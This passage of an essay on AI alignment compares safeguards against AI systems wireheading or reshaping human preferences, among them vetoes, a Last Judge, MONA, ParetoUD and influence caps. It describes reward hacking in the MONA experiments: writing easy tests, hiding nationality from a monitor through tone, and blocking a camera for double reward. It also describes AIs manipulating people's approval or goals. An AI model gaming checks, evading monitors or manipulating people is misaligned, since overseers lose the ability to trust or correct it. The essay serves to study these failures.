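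But the veto also gives the AI a reason to keep the racist as he is. Suppose he would rate his life at 6 out of 10 if he stayed the same. If he got to know his new neighbours, he would lose his prejudice and rate it at 8. His present self rejects that successor, so the AI counts the 8 as a 0 and gains six points by keeping him away from the neighbours. This is lock-in, and an AI that enforces it is taking sides. The neighbours also have to live with the result, but they have no say in whether the changed man counts as a valid continuation of the present one.

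A narrower veto would apply only to changes the AI causes, so he could meet his neighbours without losing his score. The designer would then need a way to tell which changes the AI caused.

### Giving the models all the facts

Dolores's suggestion of giving the models all the AI's facts would at least remove racism that depended on factual mistakes.

An example from Yudkowsky supports the idea. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A isn't much help, since he asked for it only because he was wrong about where the diamond was. Similarly, a man who refuses his tolerant successor because he believes his neighbours are criminals might change his answer if he learned that they aren't.

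A person may know all about their neighbours and still not want to live near them. Yudkowsky's abolitionists would be in a similar position if learning the facts about interracial marriage didn't remove their disgust. Full information would not change what such people veto.

Full information also changes the person who answers. Fred would need years of study before he could help design an AI, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become by then. So perhaps today's Ruta should vote on whether the informed Ruta is a valid continuation of her before the informed Ruta votes on the drugged one. If today's Ruta says no, the informed model has no authority to speak for her. If nobody asks her, the AI has replaced her with a different voter without her consent.

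*The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* describes a stranger failure. Designers want to give a veto to an improved version of a man called Steve, but they have misunderstood what a human mind is, so their program produces something based on Steve's neurons that isn't quite Steve. It understands what has happened and sees that the plan is bad, but it approves the plan because it knows it didn't come from a human and feels uncomfortable overruling humans. Steve doesn't object either, because he doesn't understand the problem.

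One might require the improved mind to approve of the method that produced it. The same post points out that this favours minds that approve of any method that leads to them. If every sensible way of improving Steve yields someone who distrusts such minds, the requirement may give his veto to a mind of the kind he distrusts.

The word "all" raises a further difficulty for wireheading, because the facts about the drug include what it is like to take it. A model might need something close to a dose to fully understand the pleasure, and its approval would then be open to the same doubt as the drugged Ruta's. If the designer leaves out what the drug feels like, a hedonist can object that Ruta is refusing something she doesn't understand.

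### Why a zero is not a block

Even if each person understands the question and answers it wisely, a refusal only changes one number in an average. The figures here and in the rest of this section are illustrative. Ten people rate their ordinary lives at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI considers wireheading all of them. Nine accept their wireheaded selves, who would each give a rating of 1, and one refuses, so his rating becomes 0.

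| Future | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life for everyone | (10 × 0.8) ÷ 10 | 0.80 |
| Wireheading for everyone | (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 | 0.90 |
| Wireheading only for the nine who accept | (9 × 1 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 10 | 0.98 |

The AI prefers wireheading everyone to leaving everyone alone, so the tenth person's refusal doesn't stop the wireheading. Dolores could fairly point to the last row, where the veto gives an AI that can treat people separately a reason to spare him.

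The AI may not be able to spare him without lowering the other nine people's scores by much. If the drug goes into the shared water supply and he needs a separate supply, the AI will provide it only if doing so lowers their scores by less than 0.8 points in total, or about 0.09 each. If the loss would be larger, it drugs him along with the rest.

The share of people who must accept also depends on how good ordinary life is. If everyone who accepts scores 1 and everyone who refuses scores 0, wireheading everyone scores higher than ordinary life whenever the share who accept is larger than the ordinary average. If that average is 0.8, more than 80% of people must accept. In a miserable population that averages 0.3, wireheading everyone would score higher even if only 40% accepted and the other 60% refused.

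Once the AI has overridden the tenth person, his score is 0, the minimum, whether he is blissful or in agony, so the AI has no reason to treat him well. And if he rates death at 0.1, the AI would kill him rather than wirehead him, because killing him raises the average from 0.90 to 0.91.

Dolores had also suggested that people report their satisfaction in standard deviations from the average, which makes zero an average score rather than a low one. Suppose today's mean rating is 6 out of 10 and the standard deviation is 2. Ruta's gloomy neighbour rates his life at 3, so he reports −1.5. If the AI turns him into something he refuses to become, the veto raises his score to 0. The AI therefore has a reason to give everyone below the average a future they would veto.

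The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, as Nisan pointed out elsewhere in the discussion, so the effect of scoring a refusal as zero depends on where the designer puts zero. A simple fix is to give a refusal the lowest score in the common range that Dolores wanted every report to fit, but the other nine could still outvote the tenth.

### Blocking a future outright

Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, asked whether the AI should rule out every future that contains an unapproved self, or whether there were degrees of approval. Dolores said she needed to think harder about how to implement the approval judgements, but she still thought something like her design could work as a fallback plan.

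Ruling such futures out would give the tenth person a real veto, but it would give everyone else one too. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing a given future, the chance that somebody in a town of 1,000 would refuse it would be about 0.1%. In a world of eight billion, about 8,000 people would refuse, and the AI might never find a future that everyone accepted.

A block therefore needs a default outcome for when people have refused everything else. For the Last Judge, the default is to leave the AI switched off. Yudkowsky thinks that until the AI is irrevocably in motion, anyone in charge can say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. This works well for an AI that nobody relies on. But if Ruta's town already gets its medicines through the AI, switching it off would create a future that many of her neighbours would refuse.

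Leaving people alone doesn't guarantee their approval either. If the AI does nothing, Ruta will still age, change her mind and perhaps become someone her present self would reject. The designer has to exempt doing nothing from the veto, or the AI may have no default to fall back on.

Arbital describes a procedure in which the AI first works out what everyone on Earth would want on reflection. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, and uses their combined view to accept or reject the first result. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would show no concern for others if it had unchecked power. It checks the new result against the contributors' combined view in the same way. After a second rejection, the AI defaults to shutting down safely, and people decide what to do next.

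The contributors must judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, without comparing it to the fallback. Otherwise, people could reject an acceptable result because they preferred the fallback. Similarly, if one man in Ruta's town liked the default better than anything on offer, or pretended to, he could block every improvement until his neighbours gave him what he wanted.

People are also tempted to remove a strict veto. *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* describes a scenario in which a sensible team's judge keeps refusing. The team members reasonably conclude that the judge is probably faulty, and they fear that a rival is about to launch something much worse. They disable the judge, which was in fact right, and go ahead.

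### Fifty small steps

Ruta may refuse a large change but accept the same change in small steps. Suppose the AI wants to raise the lowest rating she ever gives from 3 to 8, so that she would still give an 8 in the week of her daughter's funeral. Today's Ruta would refuse. The AI instead proposes raising the minimum by 0.1 a year. Each year, the current Ruta agrees to become very slightly harder to upset, and after fifty years her lowest rating is 8.

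If a step of 0.1 is one unit, Ruta never accepted a change of more than one unit at a time, but the changes add up to fifty. This doesn't break the rule, because the AI makes a new decision each year, and "the present self" means the Ruta of that year.

Dolores's requirement that all past versions approve closes this gap. The Ruta of fifty years ago is one of those versions, and she accepts only successors within one unit of herself, so Ruta's minimum can never rise above 3.1.

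It can't rise above 3.1 for any other reason either. If the rule applies to all her traits, Ruta can't grow much braver, kinder or less religious than she was at the earliest age the judge consults. This is lock-in again, and it gives control to her least tolerant past self. If she spent a year in a strict sect at nineteen, her nineteen-year-old self could veto changes for the rest of her life.

The rule can also leave a person with no acceptable future. The original Bob refuses to become a conspiracy theorist. If he becomes one anyway, he may then refuse to change back. Both refusals now come from past versions of Bob, so he scores zero whether he stays a conspiracy theorist or changes back, and the AI gains nothing by helping him.

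A designer could consult only the versions from the past ten years. Ruta could then move by one unit every ten years, or five units in fifty. This limits the speed of change but not its direction, so a patient AI would still reach its goal after 500 years. That may be enough protection for someone with an ordinary lifespan, though the limit would also slow many welcome changes.

The best argument for letting small steps add up is that ordinary lives work this way. A seven-year-old might be dismayed by the person she will be at fifty, but nobody thinks that makes the fifty-year-old a mistake. Ruta's case seems worse because the AI chose the end result and arranged every step. But we can't tell from yearly approvals whether the person or the AI directed the changes.

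### Ten thousand candidates

The veto also has to work when the AI searches through many possible futures. Suppose the AI considers 10,000 wireheaded futures for Ruta, and her present self has a one in a thousand chance of mistakenly accepting each. On average, she would accept ten of them. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she rejects all 10,000 is roughly 1 in 22,000.

The judge then ranks the remaining futures. The ten wireheaded futures that slipped through have ratings of 10, and Ruta's ordinary life has 7.7, so all ten go to the top of the list. A check that is right 99.9% of the time has made almost no difference to the outcome. To bring the chance of any mistake down to 1%, the present self could make no more than one mistake per million checks.

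Ruta's mistakes wouldn't be independent, which could make the veto much safer than the calculation suggests. If she objects to drugs on principle and refuses every future that involves one, a thousand new drugs give the AI no more chances than a single drug would. But shared mistakes can also make the veto less safe. If she never thinks to ask whether her friends are paid, every future with paid friends may get past her.

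*The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* describes a related danger, which is that a check can fail exactly where the AI's goal is wrong if the same false assumption lies behind both the goal and the AI's model of the person with the veto. This could happen with Ruta's veto because the same AI predicts both the future and what she would say about it. If it wrongly believes that people don't much mind being deceived, it may design a future that involves deception and then predict that she would approve. The post compares such a safeguard to a seatbelt, which helps a careful driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

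A better reply is to have the AI search fewer candidate futures. With ten candidates instead of 10,000, the chance that a wireheaded future gets past the veto is about 1%. Yudkowsky's limit of three attempts has the same effect, although he proposed it to stop people from picking outcomes that suited them. Arbital warns against a dozen attempts because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. But an AI restricted to ten futures may also miss the best ordinary one.

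A designer could also rank the surviving futures by the scores today's Ruta gives them, as in Hibbard's design, instead of by the ratings of the people in them. A wireheaded future then wouldn't rank first just because the wireheaded Ruta loved it. It might still rank high, since the futures today's Ruta doesn't veto are likely to look good to her.

### Who describes the future

Ruta can't inspect ten years of someone else's life in full, so she must rely on a description. The AI could truthfully describe the same woman in two very different ways. It might say that she is healthy and busy, sees friends every day and hasn't been miserable since the spring. Or it might say that an implant controls her mood, her friends receive a salary, and she gave her life an 8 in the week her daughter died.

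If the AI's score depends on Ruta's approval and the AI writes the description, it will choose the wording she is most likely to accept. If it can write twenty truthful descriptions of a future, and she has an independent 10% chance of accepting each, there is about an 88% chance that she would accept at least one. The AI can use its model of her to find out which one before it officially asks.

The obvious remedy is to have the description written by a separate system that gains nothing from Ruta's approval. Another system could write the most damning truthful description, and she could read both. This would probably expose the implant and the salaries. It might also make her refuse too much, since a skilled critic can make almost any life sound dreadful, including her current one.

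The designer could instead require answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether she is on any drug, whether she believes anything important that is false, and whether today's friends would recognise her. A list would give the AI less choice about what to mention. But whoever writes it has to know in advance what matters in a life, and an AI could look for futures that are bad in a way the list doesn't cover. Patching T had the same problem, although here Ruta can at least notice things the list leaves out.

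Letting Ruta talk to her future self avoids a written summary but creates a new way to influence her. The future Ruta knows her secrets, shares her sense of humour and sincerely loves the implant. If approval raises the AI's score, the AI also has a reason to make the future Ruta persuasive. Arbital describes an extreme version of this problem, in which looking inside the AI's predictions could expose a person to material that directly takes over their mind. Restricting the Last Judge to a single bit of output doesn't limit what the judge is exposed to.

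Dolores noted that the right way to ask would depend on how detailed the models were and whether they could realise that they were models. A model of Ruta that knew its purpose might take more care, because it would understand that the real Ruta had to live with the answer. It might also distrust the description and refuse everything, and the AI would then have to use the default.

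## Limits on influence and consent from every self

A veto still lets the AI change Ruta in any way she will accept, and an AI that searches for such changes may find bad ones. Other safeguards limit the changes themselves. Most compare what the AI does with the do-nothing baseline, which is how Ruta's life and preferences would develop if the AI never acted.

Without an AI's involvement, a person's preferences could develop in several ways, each with some probability. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change the AI makes to those probabilities. Making Ruta slightly more likely to take up chess therefore counts as influence, and so does preventing a change of mind she would otherwise have had.

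### The person she would have become

The mildest of these rules scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the AI:

Natural-shift score = sum of P(θ, t | do nothing) × R(θ; s(t), a(t), s(t+1)), over every step t and cognitive state θ

P(θ, t | do nothing) is the probability that she would be in state θ at step t if the AI did nothing. As before, R is the value a person in state θ gives to that step in the world.

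If Ruta would never take the drug on her own, making her love it doesn't raise this score. The rule also reduces lock-in. Suppose there is a 70% chance that, if left alone, she would prefer the city in five years. If she does, she would rate a city flat 0.9 and her village 0.4. If she still prefers the village, she would rate them 0.2 and 0.8. The flat scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69, and the village scores 0.52, so the AI has no reason to stop her from changing her mind.

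But the formula doesn't account for the Ruta who actually exists at the time. If she still loves the village after five years, the flat still scores 0.69, and the AI would still prefer to move her.

A designer could recalculate the baseline at every step from the person's current state, but Carroll and colleagues find that the AI may then keep showing Bob conspiracy theories forever. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. Left alone, he would be his original self from the next step on, so the AI scores the present step by the conspiracy theorist's preferences and all later steps by the original Bob's. Its best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once more and then stop. But at the next step he is still a conspiracy theorist, so the AI recalculates and makes the same plan again.

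The rule doesn't help Derek, the reluctant poet, either. Under the baseline, he would keep dreaming of being a poet, so the AI scores his life by the preferences he would have in that case and pushes him into a career he hates.

### Forbidding any departure

A stricter rule lets the AI maximise the real-time score, but only with policies that satisfy

P(sequence of cognitive states | policy) = P(sequence of cognitive states | do nothing)

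This rule blocks the drug, the conversion of Bob, and Derek's unhappy career. It may also block mending the roof, because a cognitive state includes emotions and beliefs, and Ruta would feel relieved and know that her house was dry. The designer could apply the rule only to her deeper preferences, but would have to decide which ones those were.

Some systems also have no obvious way to do nothing. A news site has to put something on its front page. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranked stories by readers' votes would probably show it by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, the rule would require the site to leave its readers as disillusioned as clickbait would have made them.

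### One step at a time

The AI could also stop planning ahead. At each step it would choose the action with the highest

R(θ(t); s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

and ignore everything that followed. Such an AI would never convert the original Bob, because the first step costs 100 points and the gains come later. It would keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already liked them.

It would also still choose clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait 3 and real news 2. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and from then on she rates everything the site shows her 0. A site that looks only one step ahead picks clickbait because its immediate rating is higher.

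A site that plans five steps ahead gets 10 from showing news throughout and only 3 if it opens with clickbait. Its best plan is to show news four times and then clickbait on the last step, which gets 11, because by then it has no future readers to lose. The planning AI in the original example also saves clickbait for the end.

The natural-shift rule does worse. In the baseline, the site shows only news and the reader stays trusting, so the AI gives clickbait the trusting reader's score of 3 at every step. It shows clickbait five times and counts 15 points, but the real reader enjoys only the first headline.

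Whether a one-step AI would drug Ruta depends on when it collects her rating. If she rates the step beforehand, she can object. If the app asks her an hour after the tea and the AI counts that hour as part of the step, the drug takes effect in time to raise her rating.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a short horizon. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by how long it predicted a user would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but the prediction depended on what it would recommend next, and engineers retrain such systems on the results of earlier recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, repeating this cycle leads to the same behaviour as planning for the whole session, though they concede that real recommender systems are messier. Dolores's judge would have a ten-year horizon even if it chose one action at a time,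 because it chooses by predicted satisfaction ten years later.

### Approval in advance

An AI that ignores the future is bad at anything that takes preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the AI chooses the action a with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

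where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps never count toward an earlier action.

Fetching a ladder does nothing for Ruta's roof by itself, but an overseer can see what the ladder is for and approve. If the AI drugs her tea instead, her later rating of 10 adds nothing to the reward for drugging it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the drug as a trick, as long as they see no reason to approve it.

 

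Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so it earned a high reward for bad code. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, which the researchers confirmed with tests the model hadn't written.

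In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner conveyed it through tone instead, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raising doubts about an English teacher's identical ones. The MONA learner did about as well as possible without using nationality.

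The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary learner still hid it.

In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and finished.

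In the variation of the loan experiment most relevant to wireheading, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score, instead of asking an overseer whether the rewritten application looked good. The trick reappeared because the learner could use its tone to steer the frozen copy. Similarly, if an overseer approved steps after seeing how satisfied Ruta was, the AI would again have a reason to drug her.

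MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks such as flattery, and the AI still gains by making its current action look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge and combining MONA with other safeguards. The method also gives up good plans that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would have found "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they didn't recommend using MONA for the AI systems of the time.

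None of the experiments involved changing a person. If Ruta is the overseer, the AI has no incentive to influence her today so that she approves more tomorrow. But she may still change as a side effect of steps that each looked harmless, and by the time she approves the fiftieth step, the first forty-nine may have shaped her judgment.

### A veto for every self

The real-time score can be higher when an AI influences a person, even if every version of that person is against it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the original self rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer that the AI do nothing. But the changed self rates both options higher, so influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25, or 45, against 15 for three steps of doing nothing. An AI that raised Ruta's lowest rating from 3 to 8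 would raise its score in much the same way.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, never adds one self's numbers to another's. Write EU(θ, π) for the total that a person in state θ would expect to give to everything that happens under policy π. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, do nothing) for every reachable θ

The AI then chooses a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

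The rule works like a veto held by today's Ruta and by everyone the AI could turn her into. It avoids some problems with Dolores's veto. A refusal blocks the policy, so other people's high ratings can't outweigh it. Doing nothing is always available as a default, because no self can rate it below doing nothing, so it always passes. Exaggeration doesn't help either, because if Bob doubles all his numbers, both sides of the inequality double and the answer stays the same.

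Over three steps, the original Bob scores doing nothing at 30. Showing him conspiracy theories even once replaces a +10 with a −100, which lowers the total to −80, so he blocks every policy that includes them. The converted Bob would welcome them but can't require them, so the AI does nothing.

Diana, who was tired on the couch, has the same numbers as Bob, so the AI trainer leaves her there. The table compares the rules when the starting person is the original Bob, an ambitious Derek, a trusting reader or a tired Diana.

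| Rule | Bob | Derek | The reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shift score | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Clickbait | Left alone |
| No departure from baseline | Left alone | Left alone | News | Left alone |
| One-step horizon | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Clickbait | Left alone |
| ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone | News | Left alone |

Showing news counts as doing nothing here, so ParetoUD and the ban on departures do nothing in all four cases.

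ParetoUD requires every reachable self to agree to an action. A self counts as reachable if any policy has some chance of producing it, so a more powerful AI has more selves to satisfy. If the AI could persuade Ruta that leaks are charming, the Ruta who would then like leaks can block the repair of her roof, even though the AI has no intention of persuading her. Similarly, if the AI could talk a convinced hedonist out of hedonism, the man he would become can block the electrode he wants now. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

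Sometimes the selves do agree. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could argue for either career. If every possible Taylor prefers both careers to staying stuck, arguing for either one can pass, and the rule may leave the choice between them open.

A person's selves can also all approve of something doubtful. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His original self and his frightened self both prefer two units to one, and neither scores being made afraid, so ParetoUD chooses to frighten him. Yet the score he gives his own days falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target.

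### Averaging the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a less demanding approach to choices that change what a person values. In a theory he published in 2019, the person maximises a weighted average of her present and future utilities. Goldstein, a philosopher who applies the theory to AI, writes the average as

U_G = sum of α(i) × U(i), over the present self and every future self i

where U(i) is the utility that self i gives to the outcome and α(i) is that self's weight. The weights here add up to 1.

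In the earlier example, today's Ruta gave her ordinary life 0.77 and the drug 0.20, and the drugged Ruta gave the drug 1. Suppose that every Ruta who lives the ordinary life gives it 0.77. If today's Ruta has weight w and her drugged selves share the rest, the drug scores

0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w

The drug beats the ordinary life whenever w is below about 0.29. With one present self and one future self, equal weights give the drug 0.6 and it loses. If the designer instead divides Ruta's future into three selves, one, five and ten years from now, equal weights give the drug 0.8 and it wins, even though it is no better than before.

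Pettigrew noticed that equal weights favour whichever choice will make a person's values best fit the life she ends up with. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to her present ones. If each of the three drugged selves has a tenth of the weight of today's self, the drug scores (0.2 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 1.3, or about 0.38, and loses easily.

A fixed discount isn't enough if the scale has no upper limit. Goldstein imagines an AI that has made 500 paperclips, worth one point each. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or switch to a goal that gives 10 points per staple and make 500 staples. Keeping the goal is worth 1,000 points. If the old and new goals are weighted equally, switching is worth (500 + 5,000) ÷ 2, or 2,750.

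This AI would let people correct its goals, as Goldstein intends, but it would also have a reason to manipulate them into giving it a goal that is easy to score well on. To remove that reason, the designer must give the staple-making self a weight of no more than 1/9. If staples were worth 100 points each, the limit would be 1/99. The weight has to fall about as fast as the points per staple rise, and how to set it exactly is still an open question.

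Weighting future selves by their closeness to the present self also discounts those who have changed for the better. If a slave owner would later become an abolitionist, his abolitionist self would get very little say.

### Caps on how far and how fast

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use distance between preferences as a limit instead of a weight. Their AI tries to improve a person's estimated well-being, but only by policies that meet several conditions. The condition on influence starts from

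Δ(t) = d(expected θ(t) with the AI, expected θ(t) on the baseline)

where d is a measure of distance. It then requires that

sum of Δ(t) over all steps ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B caps the total change, and δ_max is meant to cap its speed. As written, though, δ_max limits how far Ruta can be from the baseline at any moment, regardless of how quickly she gets there. It would allow an overnight jump of size δ_max but rule out a slightly larger change spread over fifty years. Limiting speed would require comparing each step with the one before.

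The first cap counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose the allowance, B, is 20, and the AI helps Ruta grow fond of choir practice, which puts her one unit from the baseline. After twenty steps the AI has used up the allowance, so it would have to undo that fondness or never take her there to begin with.

Comparing expected states can also hide large changes. Suppose Ruta's interest in moving would be 5 out of 10 on the baseline, and the AI's campaign is equally likely to leave her at 0 or 10. The expected value is still 5, so Δ is zero. Comparing the full range of possibilities would reveal the change.

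The choice of distance measure is harder to settle. Kanwal and Tran list several, including the sum of the differences and the straight-line distance. Suppose one AI shifts five of Ruta's minor tastes by 2 points each, and another lowers her concern for her daughter by 8. The change in tastes is larger by the sum of the differences (10 versus 8) but smaller by straight-line distance (about 4.5 versus 8). To pick the measure that counts the worse change as larger, a designer must already know which change is worse.

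The designer also chooses the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a no-intervention baseline works badly where a person is already heading for harm, as with addiction. If Ruta were drifting into heroin use, an AI that got her off it would be using up its allowance for influence.

Their framework has four other conditions:

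- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind her preferences don't grow, on average.
- Empowerment requires the AI to protect her future options more strongly when it is less sure what she wants.

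A wireheaded Ruta could meet most of these conditions. If she wants nothing but pleasure at every level, her wants don't conflict. She endorses the outcome, since her final self is the one judging it. If the AI has told her the truth, she has no new false beliefs, although this condition would rule out lying about the nursing exam. Empowerment might protect her, but that protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident about what she wants. Stopping the drug therefore depends mostly on the caps.

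Kanwal and Tran call their mathematics a sketch. They report no experiments and set no values for the caps, so there is no evidence yet that a cap loose enough to allow good teaching would also stop wireheading.

### Teaching and therapy

Good teachers change what their pupils want, and many people see a therapist because they hope to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or therapist. Kanwal and Tran add that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

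The size of a change doesn't show whether it is wireheading, because curing a phobia can also transform someone's life, and most people would welcome that. Prior consent is a better guide, since the phobic patient asks for the cure and Ruta never asked for the drug. But it can mislead, because Synofzik's patient asked for more current, and small children don't ask to learn to read. Approval afterwards is a worse guide than prior consent, because people who have been drugged approve as readily as people who have been cured.

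The method of influence also helps to tell them apart, though it is an imperfect guide. Most people would object to lies and secret doses, and an honest argument seems fair. But antidepressants act on the brain directly and can help a great deal, and an AI could frighten the man in the water example using only true facts about dehydration.

To treat Bob and Diana differently, an AI also needs information that their identical scores leave out, such as whether the theories are false and whether Diana is ill.

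People's preferences about how they change would supply some of that information, and might have helped Derek. Bob could object to being converted by a stream of videos but welcome changing his mind in response to good evidence. The man in the water example could also object to being frightened. But the AI could influence these preferences too, and a designer would again have to choose which version of Bob to ask.

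Using a human professional as the baseline avoids some of these questions, because it allows an AI about as much influence as people already accept from one another. But this baseline would also hold back an AI tutor that taught better than any human. For the drug in Ruta's tea, the closest professional is probably a doctor like Synofzik, who treated his patient's illness and refused to raise the voltage above 3 volts. An AI held to that standard wouldn't drug her, but the standard comes from Synofzik's judgement of how much happiness was good for his patient.
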